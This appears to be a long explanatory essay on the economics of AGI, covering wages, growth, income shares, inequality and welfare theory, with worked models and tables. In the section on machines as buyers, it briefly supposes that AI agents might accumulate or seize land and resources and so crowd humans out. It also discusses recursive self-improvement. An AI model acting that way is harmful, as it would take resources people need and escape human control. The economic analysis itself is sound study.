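*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *T*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *T* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY*/*L*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and that AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only about half, because the supply of land is fixed. *A* would then have to double to restore the old wage.

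Barnett accepts that AI would speed up invention, which might raise wages for many years, but he argues that invention must eventually slow down. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would then hold wages down, as land did before the Industrial Revolution. At that time, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarcer. When AGI can do the same work, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running the AGI. If that is less than the cost of feeding a person, wages can stay below subsistence permanently.

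Barnett puts the chance of starvation wages at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument from physical limits gives little support to the 20-year estimate, because he thinks those limits are far away. For that period, he has to rely on the claim that AI systems will multiply faster than factories and railways, and he concedes that this version is imprecise because AI would also help build the factories. His argument that comparative advantage can't rule out starvation wages is much stronger than his argument about when they might arrive.

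Low wages would not have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They have an interest in the question, as they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their prediction depends on whether most people would own enough, which is a question about the distribution of income and has little to do with comparative advantage.

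### Restrepo's wage result

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, turned the worked example's wage ceiling into a general result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the total amount of compute grows without bound. He counts the energy that robots need for physical work as part of compute. His derivation goes roughly as follows:

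1. For each kind of work, find how much compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. In the example above, this is 1/100 of a machine-hour for research and 1/20 for cleaning.
2. A worker is most useful in the job where she saves the most compute. Here that is cleaning, so her hour is equivalent to 1/20 of a machine-hour.
3. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, an extra hour of her labour is worth exactly as much to the economy as the compute it saves.
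4. In a competitive market, her wage therefore equals that amount of compute multiplied by the value of a unit of compute.

Restrepo points out that comparative advantage doesn't require machines to leave cleaning to people altogether. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so machines eventually do some of the same work as people, which determines people's pay. People may have a few less essential jobs to themselves, such as hospitality or crafts, but these pay less than the cost of the compute needed to automate them, because someone would automate them if they paid more.

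In this model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising, and the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁸ for all of humanity, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. But his result describes the long run. He puts today's total for computers at 10²¹, far less than all human brains together even on his lowest estimate.

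Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced there what they produced before AGI existed. This move can't increase total output, because a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources. The group must therefore have been contributing at least as much outside the zone as it can inside. Since workers are paid what they contribute, their wages with AGI can't be lower than their wages before it.

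This argument works only if nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. If the zone also needs land or energy, it must outbid the AGI economy for them, as Restrepo acknowledges. Barnett's starvation wages come from scarce land and energy, so the two results don't contradict each other. The argument is also about total wages, which can rise while many people's pay falls.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's work, that he compares full automation with no automation. Workers already use computers, and moving from partial to full automation might leave them worse off. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

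How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If compute is the bottleneck, Restrepo finds that each wage changes smoothly, because firms automate a task only when enough compute is available to make it worthwhile. If knowing how to automate is the bottleneck, wages jump. The last people who can do an essential task earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as a machine can do the task.

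Automation may replace workers slowly. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which estimates that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Epoch AI measured a much faster fall for language models, 13-fold or about 92 per cent a year. How soon a given job is automated therefore depends on whether its costs fall more like those of workplace cameras or those of language models.

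### What could keep human work valuable

Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply where customers specifically want a human, as when artists pay live models. People still pay to watch humans play chess, though programs have beaten the best players for decades. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that such cases go very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He seems to be right about medicine, where people mainly want to get well. In sport, pay depends on how much people want to spend on human performers and how many people try to become one. Today, a few athletes earn fortunes, while most earn little or nothing from their sport.

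Laws could also keep wages up. A cap on data centres would move the economy towards the right-hand column of the table, where the worker can earn up to $100 an hour. But owners would then collect $2,000 for a machine-hour that costs $2 to provide, so they would gain far more than workers. A tax of $1,998 per machine-hour would raise the wage ceiling just as much and give the difference to the government. Under both policies, society would lose whatever the missing machines would have produced. A law that reserves a job for people removes competition from machines in that job only. The wage there may still fall if everyone who has lost other work tries to enter it.

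Teams are a less obvious source of value. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), from Google DeepMind, models an economy of fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six are writers, with the reverse. The other two are coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help larger teams work together. A firm's score is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills in the two tasks, so a low average in either task sharply lowers the score. A coder working alone scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both tasks and scores 5, although no member's skills have improved.

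AI then enters the economy. Firms can run as many copies as they like, and the table lists wages as multiples of the cost of one copy.

| What the AI can do | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Beats every person at both tasks, but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

With AI that matches the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs, and the specialists earn nearly three times what a copy of the AI costs. This fits Restrepo's rule, because a specialist in a good team does the work of about three copies. Standard tests would not show this because they compare one AI system with one person. Someone who saw a test result showing that the AI matched the average worker might wrongly expect mass unemployment.

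The protection is limited, however. Once the AI beats everyone at both tasks, specialists earn less than half the cost of a copy. The model also assumes only one type of AI, so all copies share the same weaknesses. Teams of people do well because their weaknesses differ. AI teams would have the same advantage if developers built some systems that were best at coding and others that were best at writing. So the result seems to hold mainly while AI is fairly uniform and about as good as people.

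The ability to coordinate may protect people for longer. Imas and colleagues cite early experiments in which doubling the number of AI agents raised output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. In their model, people who coordinate well become relatively more valuable as AI gets better at everything else, because they raise the output of more capable machines. If AI also learns to coordinate, those people are the first to lose their jobs.

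### When cheap labour is not worth hiring

The theorem suggests that someone would still hire a person at ten cents an hour, but it ignores the cost of dealing with a worker. In the worked example, an hour of human cleaning saves three minutes of machine time. If a machine has to spend four minutes explaining the job and checking the result, the employer does better without the person, even if she works for nothing. This holds whether a machine-hour costs $2 or $2,000, because the minutes saved and the minutes spent have the same price. So scarce compute, which protects wages by keeping machine time expensive, would not make her worth hiring.

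The effect of a fixed dollar cost depends on which column of the table applies. If insurance and a heated workplace cost $1 an hour, they more than cancel a ten-cent wage but barely reduce a $100 one. Minimum wages have a similar effect. American federal law requires most employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour, so those employers would not offer a job worth ten cents an hour.

In some tasks, quantity also can't replace quality. Twenty people can clean as many rooms in an hour as one machine, but five mediocre diagnoses don't add up to one good one. In Smith's example, an appointment with the AI doctor is worth $1,000 to the patient and one with the human doctor $200. If the AI appointment cost less than $800, the patient would prefer it even if the human doctor charged nothing. The human doctor's comparative advantage then wouldn't help her, at least in medicine.

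For these reasons, a person could have a comparative advantage but still have no job. The theorem also assumes that the stronger side trades for what it wants instead of taking it, and whether that assumption holds depends on how secure property is.

### The employment evidence so far

In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. In their update, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), the gap had grown to 19 per cent.

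Imas and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. They report that junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent and starting wages fell by 4.2 per cent. Senior workers' employment and pay have been stable or have risen. On online freelance platforms, both the number of jobs and earnings fell after AI tools appeared.

Critics have questioned whether AI is the cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back at about the same time. The Stanford economists respond by comparing workers within the same firm, which controls for any shock that affects the whole firm equally. The comparison doesn't control for shocks that affect junior programmers in particular, and a firm that regrets overhiring may well start by hiring fewer beginners. The gap widened long after 2022, which makes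 this explanation less convincing but doesn't refute it.

Other critics find no effect on the labour market as a whole. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that it could see no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT. The studies that Imas and colleagues review also show little change in total earnings or hours, although some of the data predate AI agents. These findings are compatible with the Stanford ones. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of all workers, a gap of 19 per cent would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 per cent. The Stanford economists don't claim that AI has displaced workers widely, as the title of their update shows.

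Optimists and pessimists about wages after AGI mostly expect the same thing for now, so none of this tells us much about what will happen to wages then. In Hanson's model, wages rise before they fall. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek also expects AI to raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. He adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It has done so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

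Employment data may not show that job losses are coming either. In one version of the model by Imas and colleagues, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs as AI gets steadily better at coordinating, then all lose them at once when firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that use only people.

The price of compute would be more informative. If the price stays far above the cost of building more, even when AI can do most jobs, Smith's condition holds. If the price falls to that cost, and wages in newly automated jobs fall with it, Restrepo's rule already applies to those jobs. The Stanford payroll records can't distinguish these cases, because they show what employers pay people but not what the same work would cost in compute.

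## Growth and income shares when production no longer needs people

In Restrepo's model, wages level off while output keeps rising. To work out how fast output could rise and who would receive it, economists use a production function, a formula for how much a country can produce from given inputs. The usual version is Barnett's formula without land:

*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵇ × *L*¹⁻ᵇ

Output *Y* again depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*. Capital means machines, buildings and anything else people make in order to produce more. The exponent *b* is about one third.

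This formula fits two regularities, steady growth and a fairly stable labour share. *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the economist Charles Jones, notes that American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's share of income in rich countries at 20 to 40 per cent historically, which leaves 60 to 80 per cent for labour. Because each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output, the formula always gives capital a fraction *b* of income and labour 1 − *b*.

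Suppose a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers. With *b* at one third, output rises by only 26 per cent, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. As the number of machines grows, each new one adds less output, until all investment goes to replacing those that wear out. Growth then stops unless *A* rises. If *A* rises by 1.33 per cent a year, output and machines can both grow by 2 per cent a year indefinitely, since 1.33 + ⅓ × 2 = 2.

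So growth stays at 2 per cent because a country can build machines out of what it produces but can't build workers. Whether people receive the labour share depends on the same limit. The fraction 1 − *b* goes to whoever supplies the work, so it goes to people only as long as nothing else can do that work.

### The growth rate when machines can be workers

Without that premise, the growth rate follows in four steps:

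1. Replace *L* with *M*, a stock of machines that do everything workers did. Output is now *A* × *K*ᵇ × *M*¹⁻ᵇ.
2. Doubling both *K* and *M* doubles output. If owners keep the two in proportion, output equals *B* × *Z*, where *Z* is the value of all machines and *B* is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of them.
3. Each year, people invest a fraction *s* of output in new machines, and a fraction *d* of the old ones wears out. The stock therefore changes by *sBZ* − *dZ*.
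4. Dividing by *Z* gives a growth rate of *sB* − *d*, for machines and output alike.

Suppose people invest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year.

| Yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3% |
| $1 | 20% |
| $2 | 45% |

The first row is close to present conditions, since capital in rich countries is worth roughly three years of output. Full automation at that cost would raise growth only modestly. Growth becomes explosive if machine workers are cheap relative to what they produce and last long enough. Trammell and Patel expect equipment to become obsolete faster as technology speeds up. If a fifth of it became obsolete every year, growth in the second row would be 5 per cent instead of 20.

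In this economy, a single invention that raises *B* raises the growth rate permanently. When labour is the bottleneck, a country needs a stream of inventions just to keep growing at the same rate. Trammell and Patel use this difference to argue that labour has been a bottleneck so far, because growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly steady through centuries of invention.

Nobody can manufacture land, but Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources. If that share stayed the same, the stock of machines would have to grow a million-fold before output per machine halved. They expect the share to rise eventually, and Barnett's limits would then start to matter.

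### When some tasks still need people

The main objection to all this is that machines may not be able to do everything. Suppose that output depends on automated tasks, with importance *a*, and human tasks, with importance 1 − *a*:

1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + (1 − *a*)/*H*

*X* is the amount of automated work and *H* the amount of human work, and both start at 1. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of one half, so if human work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to automated work, people cut their relative use of it by only half a per cent. As *X* grows without limit and *H* stays at 1, *a*/*X* approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − *a*). This limit is 2 if half of the work is automated, and 10 if nine tenths is.

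| Automated work | Output, *a* = 0.5 | Labour share, *a* = 0.5 | Output, *a* = 0.9 | Labour share, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 5.26 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 9.17 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

The labour share rises because the price of automated work falls faster than its quantity grows. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where the owners of the oases keep digging until it becomes a swamp. The owners sell far more water but earn less from it in total.

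If *a* is exactly 1, the human term disappears, output has no ceiling, and the labour share is zero. Automating the last 1 per cent of tasks therefore makes an enormous difference in the long run, though the difference can take a long time to appear. With *a* at 0.99, people still receive only about half of income after a hundred-fold increase in automated work.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With half the work automated, it is 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.2 and 512 at 0.9. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the United States. But those estimates come from an economy whose machines could not do most human work, so AGI might change the elasticity itself.

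If all workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks, *H* also rises, and the ceilings increase from 2 and 10 to 4 and 100.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of growth in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). They found that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can be steady and capital's share can stay constant. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 per cent, provided investment keeps up. Growth of 10 per cent would require automating about 5 per cent a year. The two regularities are therefore compatible with a long history of automation, and automation may have caused them. The labour share would fall whenever automation spread faster than the stock of machines grew. In the table, with automated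 work at 10, moving from *a* = 0.5 to *a* = 0.9 cuts the labour share from 91 to 53 per cent.

Jones calls the tasks that people still do "weak links" and thinks they could hold back growth for decades. He thinks growth might exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them.

Sceptics often use a simpler calculation. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) notes that manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise output by only 20 per cent. An elasticity of one half would reduce that gain to 11 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality, which may be true of chatbots but would not be true of AGI with good robots.

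Benjamin Jones makes a version of the objection that is harder to answer. As Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, he argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit invention even if intelligence were unlimited. AI that is competent at most tasks would therefore help invention more than AI that is brilliant at a few. An AGI could run experiments in parallel and argue with regulators, but it could not shorten a drug trial that has to run for five years.

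### Nordhaus's tests

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested for signs that explosive growth was approaching. These included faster productivity growth, and capital that grew faster than output and took a rising share of income. Information technology would also make up a growing share of that capital, and people would spend a growing share of their budgets on information goods as these got cheaper. Most of the tests were negative. A few were positive, but the trends were so slow that Nordhaus put the threshold for explosive growth about a century away.

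The same tests give a more mixed result in 2026:

- Growth is still negative. The Korea Times puts American growth at about 2 per cent.
- Labour's share is about 60 per cent in the latest scenarios from Korinek and others, at the bottom of the historical range. This is weakly positive, although measures of the share differ by several points.
- Investment in information technology is strongly positive, with $2.4 trillion going into the AI buildout.
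- Spending on AI has risen while its price has fallen steeply. This is what an explosion would require, but spending on any successful new product rises at first.

Investment would have to rise before output did, so the negative result on growth is weak evidence about the next ten years. The positive result on investment is weak evidence too, because investors can be wrong, and the Korea Times column predicts a crash. Coyle and Poquiz argue, in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, that GDP leaves out free digital services and many improvements in quality. Statisticians may therefore miss some of the gains, though they would be unlikely to miss growth of 20 per cent.

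### From Acemoglu's estimate to the 2030 scenarios

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). He estimated that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6 per cent of the economy, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

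Growth has not clearly departed from its trend since 2024, so Acemoglu's total may have been about right so far. But his inputs are out of date, because he took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, and firms now give AI agents work that those chatbots couldn't do. If AI profitably did a quarter of all tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the same multiplication would give 7.5 per cent. His method works best for small changes and was not meant for an economy in which machines can do everything.

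The assumption of human dominance is plainer in Acemoglu's earlier model with Restrepo, "The Race between Man and Machine" (2018). In that model, machines keep taking over old tasks, but people stay in work because only they can create new ones. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff objects in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that AI already helps invent new products, such as drugs. If AI can also do the new tasks, creating more of them no longer guarantees work for people.

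In "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus mainly on the limits of automation. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines automate them in that order. If there is a limit to how hard the tasks people can do get, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse, possibly sooner if automation outpaces investment. If tasks get harder without limit, and enough of the work is hard, wages can keep rising forever. They consider a business-as-usual scenario and two in which AGI arrives, one after about twenty years and the other after about five. An upper limit seems more plausible because the human brain is finite, but that reasoning may not apply to work that customers want a person to do.

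*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8 per cent and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 per cent. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median answers in the paper's survey of American adults match the substantial scenario, but this only shows what people expect. Anthropic published the scenarios and has employed Jones since the end of June 2026, so it has an interest in how readers see them.

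The fall in the labour share to 45 per cent is consistent with the bottleneck table, because automation spreads very fast in the extreme scenario. But 15 per cent growth could not last if automation then stopped. If cognitive work accounts for 40 per cent of output, automating half of it makes *a* equal to 0.2. Even if all displaced workers moved to other tasks, output could rise by only 56 per cent, or about three years of growth at 15 per cent. Any further growth would have to come from more automation or from invention.

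### Checking as the last human task

People may still be needed to check what machines have done. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of compute, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. If a person needs six minutes to check an hour of machine work, one person can check the work of ten machines. No one could rely on the work of an eleventh, because that person would have no time to check it. Catalini and colleagues think the need for checking explains why AI products first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

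They expect income to move towards whatever makes results trustworthy: reliable data to check against, proof of where something came from, and firms willing to pay when a machine gets it wrong. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Firms that automate junior work stop training the experts they will need later, and today's experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. A firm that skips the checking keeps the savings and leaves others to bear much of the risk. This could produce what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is not what anyone wanted. If so, a positive result on Nordhaus's growth test could be misleading.

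All of this depends on AI being unable to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers would share the blind spots of the systems they check. This is a good argument against using a system to check copies of itself. It is weaker against checkers trained by other developers on different data, and weaker still if human checkers make more mistakes than the machines. Liability is more durable because it rests on law, but someone can accept liability for a machine without understanding its work, as insurers often do.

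### Whether AI research feeds on itself

All the growth rates above are based on a given pace of invention, but AI could also speed up AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work, though no system can yet develop its successor alone.

Tom Cunningham and his co-authors analyse this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They speak of a self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems are enough to make progress in AI speed up, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They keep the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Whether an acceleration sustains itself depends on how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before. A simplified version of the condition needs three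 numbers:

- *f*: the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI gets 1 per cent better;
- *g*: the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 per cent;
- *h*: the percentage by which progress slows down after each 1 per cent improvement, because the easy ideas have gone.

Progress speeds up by itself if *f* × *g* is greater than *h*. With *f* = 1 and *g* = 0.6, it speeds up if *h* is 0.4 and slows down if *h* is 0.8, even if AI does all the research. Full automation of AI research is therefore not sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. Cunningham and his co-authors note that some writers have treated full automation as sufficient.

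In a METR (2026) note, two researchers call their estimates of such numbers very loose. They are least certain how much improvements in AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration early, but the researchers don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Even that would not guarantee explosive growth in the wider economy. The world would have much more automated work, but output would still stop at the ceiling unless AI also learned the remaining human tasks.

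### Who would own the machines

If production no longer needs human labour, nearly all income goes to owners of capital, so the distribution of wealth determines the distribution of income. Trammell and Patel measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent own no shares. Shares are far more concentrated than wealth as a whole, with a coefficient above 0.9. Much of what poorer households own is housing, and an ordinary house is of no use in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national coefficient on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa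 in 2014.

However, Trammell and Patel don't expect everyone to save at the same rate or earn the same return. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and invest better. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more capital used to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Under full automation, more capital would no longer have these effects. If one family's fortune grows by 12 per cent a year and another's by 8 per cent, the ratio between the two fortunes rises six-fold in fifty years. Small investors may also miss the best returns, because private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

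The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up partly because better equipment could make their workers far more productive. If equipment no longer needs workers, each country's income depends on the capital it starts with. Athey and Morton, in the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, add that a country that imports AI from a monopolist could both lose jobs and pay more for what it buys.

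Trammell and Patel propose limiting inequality with a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because investors can go elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at an interest rate of 5 per cent. At 100 per cent, this takes about seven months. Taxing land would avoid this problem, but natural resources earn too little for such a tax to limit inequality by itself.

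In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht examines the claims that the labour share will go to zero and that a global progressive capital tax is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Neither claim implies the other. For example, if everyone owned equal shares in a national investment fund, incomes could be equal even if the labour share were zero.

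The claim about tax is also stronger than Trammell and Patel's theory supports. In a note they added for economists in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in the simplest version of such an economy. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. It could keep everyone well off, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating if large investors earned higher returns. The case for taxing capital itself therefore depends on how much one objects to concentrated ownership and the power that comes with it.

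If rich owners always spent a tenth of their income on things that only people could supply, the labour share would settle at about a tenth instead of falling to zero. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is hopeful about people who make a living from content, but concedes that this may be wishful thinking in the very long run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that the key assumptions in these debates often go unstated. One of them here is that owners could still enforce their claims.

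### How better technology could lower income

Trammell and Patel worry about owners who save too much. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, shows what can go wrong if people save too little. Its model has two goods. Machines and software produce "corn", and people produce "prayer", which stands for services that can't be automated. People can also work as coders. Everyone lives for two periods of 30 to 40 years, works in the first, lives off savings in the second, and leaves nothing to their children.

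At the start, software lasts for only one period. Then an invention makes 70 per cent of it survive into the next. Coders earn more at first, because their work keeps its value for longer. But old software accumulates, and new coders have to compete with the work of dead ones. Most go back to producing prayer, whose price falls. Since only the young save, and only out of their wages, lower wages mean less saving. Part of that saving also goes into buying old software instead of building machines. A journal version of the paper appeared in October 2026, and the simulated results in the 2018 revision of the working paper are as follows:

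| Change from the starting point | People save 20% | People save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

In the first case, the labour share falls from 75.0 to 57.5 per cent. The first young generation gains the equivalent of a 14.2 per cent rise in lifetime income, while generations in the distant future lose 16.5 per cent.

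In the model, people always buy everything that firms produce. Income falls because the young can no longer afford to build enough machines to go with the software. Kotlikoff has popularised the result by asking what happens when nobody can afford to buy what robots produce, which is a little misleading. A government could prevent the loss by redistributing some of the gains to later generations, and parents could prevent it by leaving their wealth to their children. Restricting the supply of labour to push up wages would make matters worse.

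The loss also depends on machines and software being imperfect substitutes. If either could fully replace the other, more software would not lower coders' pay, and the decline would never start. Full automation alone would therefore not make a country poorer. In the formula *sB* − *d*, output shrinks only if people invest too little to replace the machines that wear out. In Benzell and colleagues' model, old people spend everything they own before they die, whereas in Trammell and Patel's, the richest families hardly spend at all. Growth after AGI depends a great deal on which assumption is closer to the truth, and this cannot be determined from the abilities of machines.

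## Market efficiency and welfare when AI systems also want things

Fast growth would not by itself make people better off, because the output might go to someone else or might not be what people want. To judge whether markets serve people, economists rely on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Both use the concept of a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

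Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome if everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, people affect one another only through trade, and everyone would always like a little more of something. Under the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving people to trade. This also requires, roughly, that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that producing on a large scale is no cheaper per unit than on a small one. Many economists treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems because of the second theorem.

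The proof of the first welfare theorem is short:

1. Suppose a market has settled, and someone proposes a different outcome that makes Ann better off and nobody worse off.
2. At market prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than her old ones, or she would have bought them already.
3. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones. If they cost less, people could have bought them and spent the change on something else they wanted.
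4. The new goods therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't supply the new goods.

This argument depends on two assumptions about persons. "Everyone" means everyone whose welfare counts, so we must already know who that is. The proof also requires us to infer what is good for Ann from what she would have bought, so her wants must exist before the market operates, and the market must not shape them. Kulveit lists versions of both among his endangered assumptions.

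### Machines as buyers

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek drops the assumption that only humans are economic agents. Economists usually describe humans as consumers with preferences and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves, supply work, and behave as if they were maximising something. He told the Darden School of Business that food for humans and electricity for machines serve the same economic function. In a second talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he adds that an entity can absorb resources without being conscious.

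Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, and machines buy 90 of them. If the country has 100 people who each need 0.2 units to survive, the remaining 10 units can support only half the people. Total output would still look healthy, and firms would have plenty of customers. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand.

If the machines' welfare counts, this outcome can be Pareto efficient, because feeding the other 50 people would take 10 units away from the machines. If it doesn't count, and the machines can spare 10 units without producing less, the outcome is inefficient. Prices and quantities are the same in both cases, so economists can't tell from market data which case applies.

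Korinek's model shows how much depends on ownership. In it, humans and machines both need land, and the amount of land is fixed. For illustration, let output be the square root of the total amount of work, let a machine do ten times as much work as a person, and let each person or machine need 0.1 units of output to maintain itself. Each population grows until maintaining it takes all the output it receives.

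| Who owns the land | Output | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| People, who also own the machines | 50 | 278 | 222 |
| Machines | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

When people own everything, machines receive only their upkeep, and the land supports almost three times as many people as before. When machines own the land, output is twice as high, but no people survive. One more person would add 0.005 units of output, a twentieth of what that person needs. The middle row assumes that the population grows until everyone is at subsistence, which doesn't describe rich countries today. If the population stayed at 100, each person could have 2.6 times the subsistence amount.

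Korinek proves that if machines keep getting more productive, the number of humans falls towards zero unless machines own nothing, have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods, or need something only humans can make. Machines and people both need land and energy, and an AGI could presumably make whatever machines need, which leaves ownership as the main protection. But machines might come to own resources by saving more patiently than people do, or might take them.

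Korinek also suggests that technology companies are early examples of such agents, since they spend heavily on improving themselves and their shareholders have little control. This stretches the idea too far. If a pension fund owns a data centre, the electricity the centre uses today may later pay for someone's retirement, whereas a data centre that owned itself would use the same electricity for its own ends. Korinek's accounts count both as absorption, so they leave out the difference between investment and consumption, which matters most for human welfare.

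### Starvation in an efficient market

People can starve in an efficient market even if only humans own things and everyone's welfare counts. Standard theory rules this out by assuming that everybody could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop this assumption and find that the usual theorems still hold, with some technical changes.

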